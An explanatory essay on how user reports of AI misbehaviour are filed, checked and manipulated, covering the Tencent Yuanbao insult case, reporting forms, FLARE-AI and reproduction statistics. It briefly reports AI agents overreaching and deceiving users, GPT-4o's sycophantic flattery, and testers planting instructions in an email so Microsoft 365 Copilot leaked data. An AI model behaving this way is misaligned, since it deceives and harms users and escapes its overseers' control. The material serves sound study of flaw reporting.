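# User Reports of AI Misbehavior as Evidence, and How They Are Manipulated

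## What a user report of AI behavior is and where it goes

A user report of AI behavior is a submission or public post saying that an AI system behaved in a certain way, such as insulting someone, leaking private data, giving dangerous medical advice or ignoring an instruction. The reporter may be a customer, a security researcher, an organization or a program. Developers use these reports to find faults that their own tests missed, researchers collect them in public databases, and legislators have begun to write rules for them. But reports are easy to make and hard to check. Anyone can forge a screenshot in minutes, a rival company or a campaign can organize hundreds of complaints, and a language model can write thousands. People therefore disagree about how much one report, or many, should count as evidence about an AI system.

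### One report, from post to database

On January 2, 2026, a user of the Chinese social media platform RedNote with the handle Jianghan complained there about Yuanbao, a chatbot that Tencent has built into its app WeChat. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) reports that Jianghan had asked Yuanbao to fix a bug that stopped an emoji feature from responding to double-clicks. The replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post story. Jianghan counted two outbursts within two hours, posted screenshots and a screen recording, and said the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language.

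The next step was triage, which means deciding which reports to examine, in what order, and who examines them. Tencent replied in the comments under the post within a day. A public post with video probably gets examined sooner than a form entry. Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had typed the insults, so Tencent checked its system logs. It found no sign of human involvement, apologized, and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

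That is good evidence that the exchange happened, since Tencent had the best records and a strong reason to deny it. It is much weaker evidence that such exchanges are rare, because Tencent put no number on "low-probability" and outsiders cannot read its logs. By Monday morning the original post had disappeared from RedNote, though copies of the images kept circulating. Even this well-documented case involves a competitor's interests. Alibaba, whose Qwen app competes with Yuanbao, owns the South China Morning Post, which disclosed the ownership in its story.

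It can be hard to tell whether reports are duplicates or independent. A duplicate describes an event or flaw that is already on record, while independent reports do not derive from one another or from a common source. The Star and Business Insider describe one user, but TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) describes "multiple users" sharing the screenshots and recordings. Yuanbao may have insulted several people, or several people may have reposted Jianghan's images. Separate victims would add a great deal to the evidence from the first report, but reposts would add nothing.

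A similar incident followed on Chinese New Year's Eve in February, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image, requested several changes, and got an obscenity about his mother instead of a greeting. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) connects this to the January complaint, and Tencent now blamed abnormal outputs during multi-turn conversations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor of AI incidents drawn from the news, lists the two cases separately, as *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) and *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026). Only Tencent can find out whether they share a cause.

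The weight of two such reports is how much they should change anyone's opinion of Yuanbao. It depends on the evidence attached, the reporter's record, and the denominator, which is the amount of use the number of reports is divided by to give a rate. If, for illustration, Yuanbao handled 20 million conversations a day and one in a million went wrong in this way, it would insult 20 people every day, and a second complaint six weeks after the first would be unsurprising. Two reports are consistent with Tencent's account, but they are equally consistent with a much more common fault that few people report.

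Tencent promised an investigation and "optimisation" in January and announced further corrective steps in February. The case became the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1382* (2026), an entry that rests on a single news article, uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its description, and carries a machine-assigned label for toxic content. The OECD's monitor classed the case as an incident with psychological harm, on reasoning that the OECD marks as AI-generated. A tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, and the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have drawn on its output, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). A post that no longer exists can therefore be counted as part of a trend. However, the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the themes in its summer roundup as editorial groupings, not measures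 of how often harms occur.

### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

A flaw is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database calls this an "issue". Security professionals call much the same thing a "vulnerability", usually with an attacker in mind.

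Organizations draw these distinctions differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flaw reporting, counts a policy violation as an incident even if nobody was harmed. Its definitions of hazard and vulnerability are identical except for a note on which profession uses which word. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) restricts "incident" to events in which the use of an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, directly or indirectly causes harm. The evaluation group METR uses the user's intent as its criterion instead. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against that intent, 25 of which combine overreach with deception.

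The nonprofit evaluator Transluce draws a different distinction, between "security vulnerabilities" and "behavioral flaws". Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, requires a security vulnerability to be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful exploitation in the near term, and fixable by a specific technical change. Nearly all other complaints (flattery, manipulation, hate speech, bad responses to users in distress) concern behavioral flaws. Transluce generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it publishes, but it decides case by case for behavioral flaws, partly because many have no known fix. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) had already pointed out that many serious bias reports that appear in the news and on social media may not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability.

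The OECD classifies Jianghan's insult as an incident, Transluce would classify it as a behavioral flaw, and it would probably not qualify for METR's list. These differences alone make it a mistake to add up counts from different organizations.

### The channels

The easiest way to report AI behavior is the feedback button under a chatbot's answer. Only the developer receives the click, usually along with the conversation. Developers also run forms, often more than one. OpenAI has a form for content that breaks its policies and another, on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, for security vulnerabilities. Bug bounties pay for valid findings, which attracts skilled reporters and people who want the money. Their scope can be narrow. For example, Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability program, and sends content violations elsewhere. Mozilla's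 0DIN, a bounty platform devoted to AI, takes reports about any company's system.

Security coordinators mediate between reporters and companies. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses a platform named VINCE to review reports, contact every affected vendor and arrange publication. It can also issue a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a software vulnerability. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does similar work for government and critical infrastructure. Since November 17, 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use a newer platform, VINCE-NT, according to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

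Public incident databases include the AI Incident Database, AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database), the AIAAIC repository of incidents and controversies, and ATLAS, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with a focus on deliberate attacks. Regulators have been slower. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this is more a duty on companies than a channel for users. On June 18, 2026, three members of the US House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333). According to the House Science Committee's summary, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database.

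Users also report AI behavior on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes the status quo as a choice between a discreet email to the developer, "never to be seen again", and a public shaming. Jianghan went public and had an apology by the next day, which helps explain why others do the same.

### What the forms collect

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these systems, in the versions online between July 2025 and January 2026, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The table gives their counts, with a range where some fields appear only after certain answers.

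| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Path to public disclosure | Shares or coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Google AI vulnerability program | 8–9 | 10–12 | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | no | no | no |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | no | yes | yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | yes | yes | yes |
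| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | no | no | yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | no | no | yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | no | yes | no |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | yes | yes | no |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | no | yes | no |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | no | yes | yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymity, nine have a path to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. (The OECD's entry is a proposed common framework, not yet a form the public can fill in.) A "yes" in the last column can also overstate what happens in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

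What a form leaves out matters more than its length. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface, another company's product) and the user's location, because laws differ. Most forms collect the model's name and leave the rest to free text. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask whether the reporter has already gone public, although recipients called this information critical for setting priorities. Several developers also wanted a session identifier, which would let them find the conversation in their logs, the only evidence that resolved any part of the Yuanbao case.

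Reporters wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put people off. Security researchers worried that near-copies of one report, with small changes to the prompt or output, could flood the system. They suggested software that compares reports by meaning, since a search for exact matches would miss the near-copies.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is the open-source system that the same group built in response. It grew out of a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) for a central body that would send standard reports to every affected party. The form opens with three yes/no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission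 and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability, or hazard) and determine which further fields appear. Six fields are required and up to 30 are available, including steps to reproduce the behavior and statistics on how often it occurs.

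FLARE-AI outputs a file in a standard machine-readable format. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or pick recipients from a list the software suggests based on their answers. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its own servers.

The flaw-reporting system launched as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes delivery as "not fully active" and limited to a few organizations that had agreed to it. One working link leads to the CERT Coordination Center, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. As of early December 2026, the developers do not appear to have announced full delivery. With the move to VINCE-NT, a report that lands in the older VINCE no longer counts as a report to CISA.

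Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI raises the number of useful reports or speeds up triage; Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work. Easier filing could also bring a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence named this as one of the main challenges for such schemes in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026).

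### Why AI reports are hard to check

An ordinary software bug usually recurs when the same version receives the same input on the same machine. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and most products choose the fragment at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can produce a polite answer a hundred times and an insult once. A single genuine screenshot therefore shows that an output is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs. For this reason, Cattell and Ghosh argue that issues in machine-learning systems must meet thresholds of statistical validity, which most software bugs do not have to meet.

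The model may also have changed since the reporter used it. Most people reach AI systems through a company's servers and cannot see which version answered them. If the developer has already fixed the problem, an honest reporter can no longer reproduce it. Two users may also have different models on the same day. A press account in the AI Incident Database says OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users a candidate version known internally as HH. Those users liked it and came back more often, but the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found it too eager to validate people. If users with and without HH had compared their experiences of ChatGPT, they would have been describing different models.

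Settings and hidden instructions matter as much, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) has the best numbers on this. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at a safety researcher's suggestion, and found that use of "goblin" had risen 175%. Later analysis traced much of the habit to an optional personality named "Nerdy", which was set by a system prompt, a block of instructions that the product puts before the conversation. OpenAI's training had inadvertently rewarded creature metaphors under that personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all others.

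A skeptic who tested the default personality would have struggled to confirm a complaint from someone using the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, so the skeptic can no longer test it either. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins, then published a command that removes the instruction. The same model now behaves differently depending on this instruction, which most of its users have never read.

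A chatbot's response can also depend on what came before the last prompt. Some chatbots keep a memory of past conversations, and Tencent pointed to the length of the exchange when it explained the February insult, so retyping the last prompt into a new window would not recreate the original conditions. Agents are also affected by whatever they read during a task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how testers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive information by planting instructions in an email. A victim of that attack could report everything they had typed without mentioning the planted instructions that caused the leak.

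A failed attempt to reproduce a report is therefore weak evidence that the report is false, unless the tester matched the version, settings, history and surrounding product, which often only the developer can do. But someone who forged a report can also blame a failed reproduction on differences in these conditions, and an outsider may be unable to tell a forged screenshot from an honest record of a rare fault.

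### Five views of what a report is worth

People who handle reports respond to this problem in different ways. Some would investigate even unproved reports, because waiting for proof means missing harms that only users can see. Others count a report only when someone else can reproduce the behavior under stated conditions and at a measured rate. Database maintainers have reason to favor recording and grouping allegations without judging whether they are true. People who take their approach from drug safety give any single report little weight and look for signals by counting many reports and comparing the counts. The most pessimistic view is that any channel with real influence will attract manipulation, including brigading (organized reporting by many accounts to make a complaint look widespread or independent), so reports become less trustworthy as more depends on them.

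## The view that unproved reports deserve investigation

People who hold this view want someone with access to the logs to investigate unproved reports, which doesn't require believing them. They argue that checking often takes little effort, while a missed fault can do serious harm. They also think users know things that developers don't, because users run into situations nobody tested and sometimes recognize a harm that a developer would miss.

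### What users notice

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. But among users who together hold millions of conversations a day, someone will see it daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a partial remedy. It estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a given bad behavior, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. The rise is regular enough to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. However, developers can only forecast behaviors that somebody has thought to define, and user reports are most useful for finding the others.

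Testers may miss other faults even when they are common. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) argues that expert auditors may lack the cultural knowledge to recognize a harm or to know where to look for it, and that some behavior is harmful only in a context they did not anticipate. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that users are well placed to find such faults because they have lived experience of the harms and see the system in its real setting.

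*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that most audits simulate a user with no history, so they miss harms that develop over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that remembers its user. This is a position paper and reports no measurements. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, according to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

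*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether users' complaints contain anything that a good model could not work out for itself. A large model planted errors in answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a simulated user's remark about the error. The large model repaired 86.3% of the answers without the remark and 95.6% with it, while the small model repaired 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. With real remarks from 1,000 conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

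The results for real conversations deserve less trust than those for planted errors, most of which the large model fixed unaided. These conversations had no known right answer, so an AI judge scored whether each revision addressed the user's remark, which favors a model that has read the remark. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

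Many critical remarks do not concern a flaw. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out the critical remarks that should apply to every user with the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. The rest were like the remark of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) accordingly treats such feedback as a noisy signal for training, though a useful one for understanding users. Such a signal can still be a good reason to investigate if doing so takes little effort.

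### The investigation threshold

An expected-value rule is the usual way to make this precise. Let *p* be the probability that a report is right, *L* the loss an inquiry would avoid if the report is right, and *C* the cost of the inquiry. Under this rule, a report warrants investigation when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose a parent tells a pharmacy that its chatbot recommended an adult dose of a medicine for a small child. The parent has no screenshot, and the safety team thinks there is only a 2% chance that the report is right. If the fault is real and nobody finds it, it will do $500,000 of damage. An engineer could spend two days searching the logs and testing similar questions, at a cost of $2,000, and would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Investigating would therefore prevent an expected $400,000 of damage if the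 report is right, or $8,000 after allowing for the 2% chance that it is. That is four times the cost of the investigation, so the team should investigate even though the report is almost certainly wrong. With these figures, the same is true for any probability above 0.5%.

The same 2% probability would not justify a public accusation. Suppose an accusation would prevent the full $500,000 of damage if the fault is real, but would cause $200,000 of damage if it is not, because customers would abandon a working tool and its maker would lose contracts. The expected benefit is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, and the expected damage is 98% of $200,000, or $196,000. With these figures, an accusation makes sense only when the probability of a fault exceeds about 29%.

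An inquiry can close that gap. If the engineer would report a fault 1% of the time when none exists, a positive finding raises the probability that the fault is real from 2% to about 62%, which is enough for a warning. If the engineer finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.4%, too low to justify a second inquiry of the same kind. The reporter has asked only for a two-day inquiry, while people who object that a 2% suspicion is unfair to the developer are often thinking of an accusation.

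The weak point is *L*, because a reporter can inflate it just by claiming more harm. Anyone who claims that a chatbot is about to kill a million people can make an inquiry look worthwhile even if the claim is very unlikely to be true. A sensible team makes its own estimate of the loss and lowers *p* when a reporter claims more harm without more evidence. It also counts only the loss that this inquiry would avoid. If ten other customers will report the same dosing error tomorrow, the first report is worth much less than $8,000.

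### Experiments with user auditors

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested whether following up ordinary people's reports of AI errors produces useful findings. They trained a program to detect whether the person in a photo was wearing glasses, and it was over 99% accurate. They then showed paid crowd workers photos it had misclassified and collected 163 written explanations of why it might have failed.

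Ten people with experience in machine learning explored these explanations in Deblinder, a tool that places similar phrases near each other on a map, so that "frames" appears close to "rims". Seven suspected that the program struggled with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark or tinted lenses. They could test a suspicion by finding more photos of the same kind, or by editing a photo, for example to darken the frames, and checking whether the program's answer changed. Such tests are necessary because failure reports contain no information about successes. The program might have handled most clear frames well, or the clear glasses in the reported photos might all have sat low on the nose.

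Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the program with 673 extra photos chosen to cover the suspected weak spots. It did better at almost every size of training set than a version trained with 644 extra photos of people with and without glasses in general, although extra photos helped less as the training set grew. This is good evidence that untrained people's explanations can point developers to a real weakness. The study didn't test false reports, because the workers saw only genuine failures.

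Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, studied harms that can't be checked against a correct answer. They asked 45 students at a US university to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. The students worked alone for 40 minutes and then had three weeks to discuss their findings in a forum. The researchers' tool, also called WeAudit, could show the results of two prompts side by side, and students used its report form to describe what they had seen, why it could be harmful, and to whom. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts.

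Next, 84 crowd workers checked the reports. On average, 80.35% of a report's verifiers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. They could say this without agreeing with the complaint or reproducing the images. When this share was low, the most common reason was unclear writing.

In a few cases, however, all the researchers understood the harm and most verifiers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters came from marginalized groups with few members among the verifiers. This is a guess about a handful of reports, but it matters for triage. A team would lose these reports if it discarded every report whose harm most verifiers didn't understand. If it used the threshold instead, it would lower *p* but might still investigate.

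Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful. One said that a checkbox marking a harm as relevant to the reporter's own identity would add weight and credibility to a report, though a dishonest reporter could also tick it. The practitioners were judging audits outside their own work, so their approval does not show that they would have fixed the reported problems.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

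In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch this before launch.

The update was the HH candidate mentioned earlier. It had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, and users had liked it in an A/B test (a trial that gives a new version to a small number of people and compares the results). But none of the pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and some expert testers inside the company said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

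The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users complained right away. One had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company says it was watching early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback, so the complaints were probably not its only evidence.

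Users had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

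*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem at Anthropic. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Taking reports seriously does not require training a model on such ratings, because a written complaint describes a problem that an investigator can check against the logs, while a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time.

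OpenAI had received a stranger warning a month earlier, in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues for a closer look. The senders described a fault quite accurately but were delighted by it, so a filter for complaints would have missed their emails.

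At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to the hospital. These cases suggest that the possible harm was large, though they do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises or that a faster inquiry would have prevented them. The April rollback only restored the late-March version, which Altman also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying".

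The accounts also differ on how specific the internal warnings were. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a fairly precise report. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a modest chance that the testers were right would have justified a few days of further checks, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

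### Unrepresentative reporters

Very few users report anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, followed 372 users through about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. They used the thumbs buttons on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Users who speak up may also want different things from the rest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who objected to the sycophantic ChatGPT as its "most vocal users", while the users in the A/B test had liked it.

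Defenders of unproved reports can reply that one genuine case is enough to discover a fault, even if the people reporting it are not a representative sample. The developer can then measure the fault's frequency in its logs. Complaints about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone, for example, led OpenAI to count words in its own traffic and measure how often the model mentioned goblins. Who the reporters are matters much more when someone wants to know how common a fault is, or whether a model has become worse overall, as users have repeatedly said of Claude.

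I think this reply works for the faults that people report, but it does nothing for the others.

 

Of the 205 labels for affected groups in the WeAudit reports, 37.1% concerned race and 31.7% gender, and no report combined education with disability. Part of the skew may come from the examples the students saw. Those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them, so their reports are also less independent than they look. But 12 of the 45 students said that seeing what others had covered nudged them toward neglected topics, and one practitioner suggested paying a bonus for reports on those topics. Cha warns that a few participants cannot represent a whole group, and that repeatedly asking marginalized users to explain what harms them demands their labor and reduces their privacy.

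Developers can also try to learn from people who never click a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* infers satisfaction from what users type next, which lets developers assess about 83% of turns. This would help them detect frustration that users don't report. It probably would not have flagged the people who wrote to Altman in March, since they were very satisfied.

### Limited time

When more reports pass the threshold than a team can examine, the team has to rank them by the expected loss avoided per hour. The pharmacy dosing inquiry takes two days, or 16 hours, and avoids an expected loss of $8,000, which is $500 an hour. Suppose another customer reports that the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. The report is 90% likely to be right, the error would cost $2,000 in lost sales, and checking and fixing it takes an hour. That avoids an expected loss of $1,800 an hour, so the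 team should handle this report first.

Splitting the inquiry into stages changes the order again. If a one-hour log search would catch half of all real dosing faults, it is worth 2% of $250,000, or $5,000, and belongs at the top of the list. Much of the practical case for investigating unproved reports depends on quick first checks like this one. Even these become impractical if too many worthless reports arrive, since somebody has to estimate *p* for each.

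Waiting to investigate can also do harm. OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming. It looked again after employees and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training on data that contained many of these mentions. The harm here was trivial, but a dangerous behavior could spread to a new model in the same way.

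AI can do some of the work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 people AI agents that suggested tests of a shopping chatbot, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Another agent grouped the findings for the practitioners who had to act on them. But participants often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change, so a report with a person's name on it may mostly reflect the AI's assessment.

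Leaving triage to a model is riskier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model compare corrected and uncorrected answers for planted errors that their large model had fixed only with the help of a user's remark. The stronger model chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. In another test, the large model judged a small model's answers. It chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the remark. An AI that screens reports is therefore likely to be least reliable on the errors that models cannot find themselves, which are the ones developers most need users to report. A team that uses one should have people review a random sample of the reports it rejects.

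## The view that a report counts only when others can reproduce it

In software security, reporters are expected to explain how to reproduce a fault: which version of the program to run, what to send it, and what result to expect. If the maintainer follows these steps and the program reveals another user's password, the maintainer has seen the fault first-hand, and it doesn't matter whether the reporter is an honest expert or a rival's employee. If nothing happens, the maintainer asks for better steps or closes the report.

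Under this rule, nobody has to guess *p* from how sincere a complaint sounds. A forged screenshot also gains the forger very little, since it cannot make the maintainer's own copy misbehave. However, maintainers still spend time trying steps that don't reproduce any fault, and language models can now write such steps by the thousand. The rule also works best for faults that appear every time, which many AI faults do not.

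### The flaw report schema

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the security report to general-purpose AI. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the schema, a report identifies the system, gives timestamps, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and includes tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, the paper also recommends statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

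One genuine output does not show how common a fault is, so the schema includes a rate, which other testers can try to refute. If a reporter says that a prompt produces an insult 30% of the time and a tester gets no insults in 20 runs, the claim is almost certainly wrong for the system the tester used. If the true rate were 30%, the chance of getting no insults in 20 runs would be less than one in a thousand.

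Jones and colleagues call this rate the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that an output sampled for one fixed prompt shows the behavior. It depends on the prompt as much as on the model. A prompt that elicits an insult 40% of the time does little harm if only one person ever sends it. A developer therefore also needs to know how often users in general encounter the behavior, which depends on what they type.

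Bug bounties make reproducibility a condition of payment. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's AI agent, and for this category alone it requires the behavior to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". SecurityWeek reports that the program as a whole pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high, because some flaws can do great damage even if they work only once. This is true at least of hijacked agents, since an attacker who sends a message with a 1% success rate to 10,000 agents can expect to hijack 100 of them. The essay also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact exploits that work only some of the time if the researcher can show that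 the result is not "a one-off fluke".

Others could still check reports under a lower threshold. If an attack works 2% of the time, 149 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The 50% rule is also imprecise, because OpenAI's announcement does not say how many attempts count. In a test of 20 attempts, an attack that works 40% of the time has about a 24% chance of succeeding at least ten times and appearing to qualify.

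### A reproduction, step by step

Suppose the parent who complained about the pharmacy chatbot had kept the conversation. A tester would start by recording all of it, including any edited messages and regenerated answers. The record should also give the model and version, the access route (the pharmacy's website, an app or a programming interface), the settings, any stored memory, and the date and time. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the tester should use the pharmacy's product rather than the model directly, because the product's hidden instructions may be causing the fault.

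Next, the tester writes down what will count as a failure, for example "recommends more than the maximum dose for the child's weight". Someone who decides this after reading the answers can push the rate up or down. The tester then sends the question 300 times, each time in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next. If six answers fail, the measured rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3% (Wilson's method).

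Varying a prompt's wording shows whether the fault depends on one odd phrase, but it also lets reporters cheat or fool themselves. Suppose that every wording fails 1% of the time and a reporter tries 50 wordings, 20 times each. There is a 57% chance that at least one wording will fail two or more times, which lets the reporter announce a prompt that failed at least 10% of the time. The remedy is to report every wording tried and rerun the worst one with fresh samples.

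To check whether the problem is specific to the system in the complaint, the tester sends the same 300 questions to a control model, either an earlier version or a competitor's. If the control never fails, the difference is probably real. If the two models were equally prone to the error, all six failures would fall on one model only about 3% of the time. With even one failure on the control, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and the tester should run more tests. If the control fails just as often, the first model still has the problem. Stanford CRFM notes that flaws often transfer between similar systems, so a second company may need the report too.

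The finished claim would read something like "6 failures in 300 runs, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%, on this version, through this website, on these dates". Neither the parent nor most other users could have produced it. Even researchers may hesitate, because terms of service can prohibit automatic data collection, and running a prompt 300 times more or less counts as that. Stanford HAI describes a proposed safe harbor that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans.

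### How many reruns are enough

If a behavior occurs with probability *p* on each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
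| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | about 3 million |

A support worker who tries a prompt 20 times and replies "we could not reproduce this" has learned very little about a fault that occurs 1% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows the same problem in practice. It took 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words). Estimated failure probabilities were near zero after a few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number.

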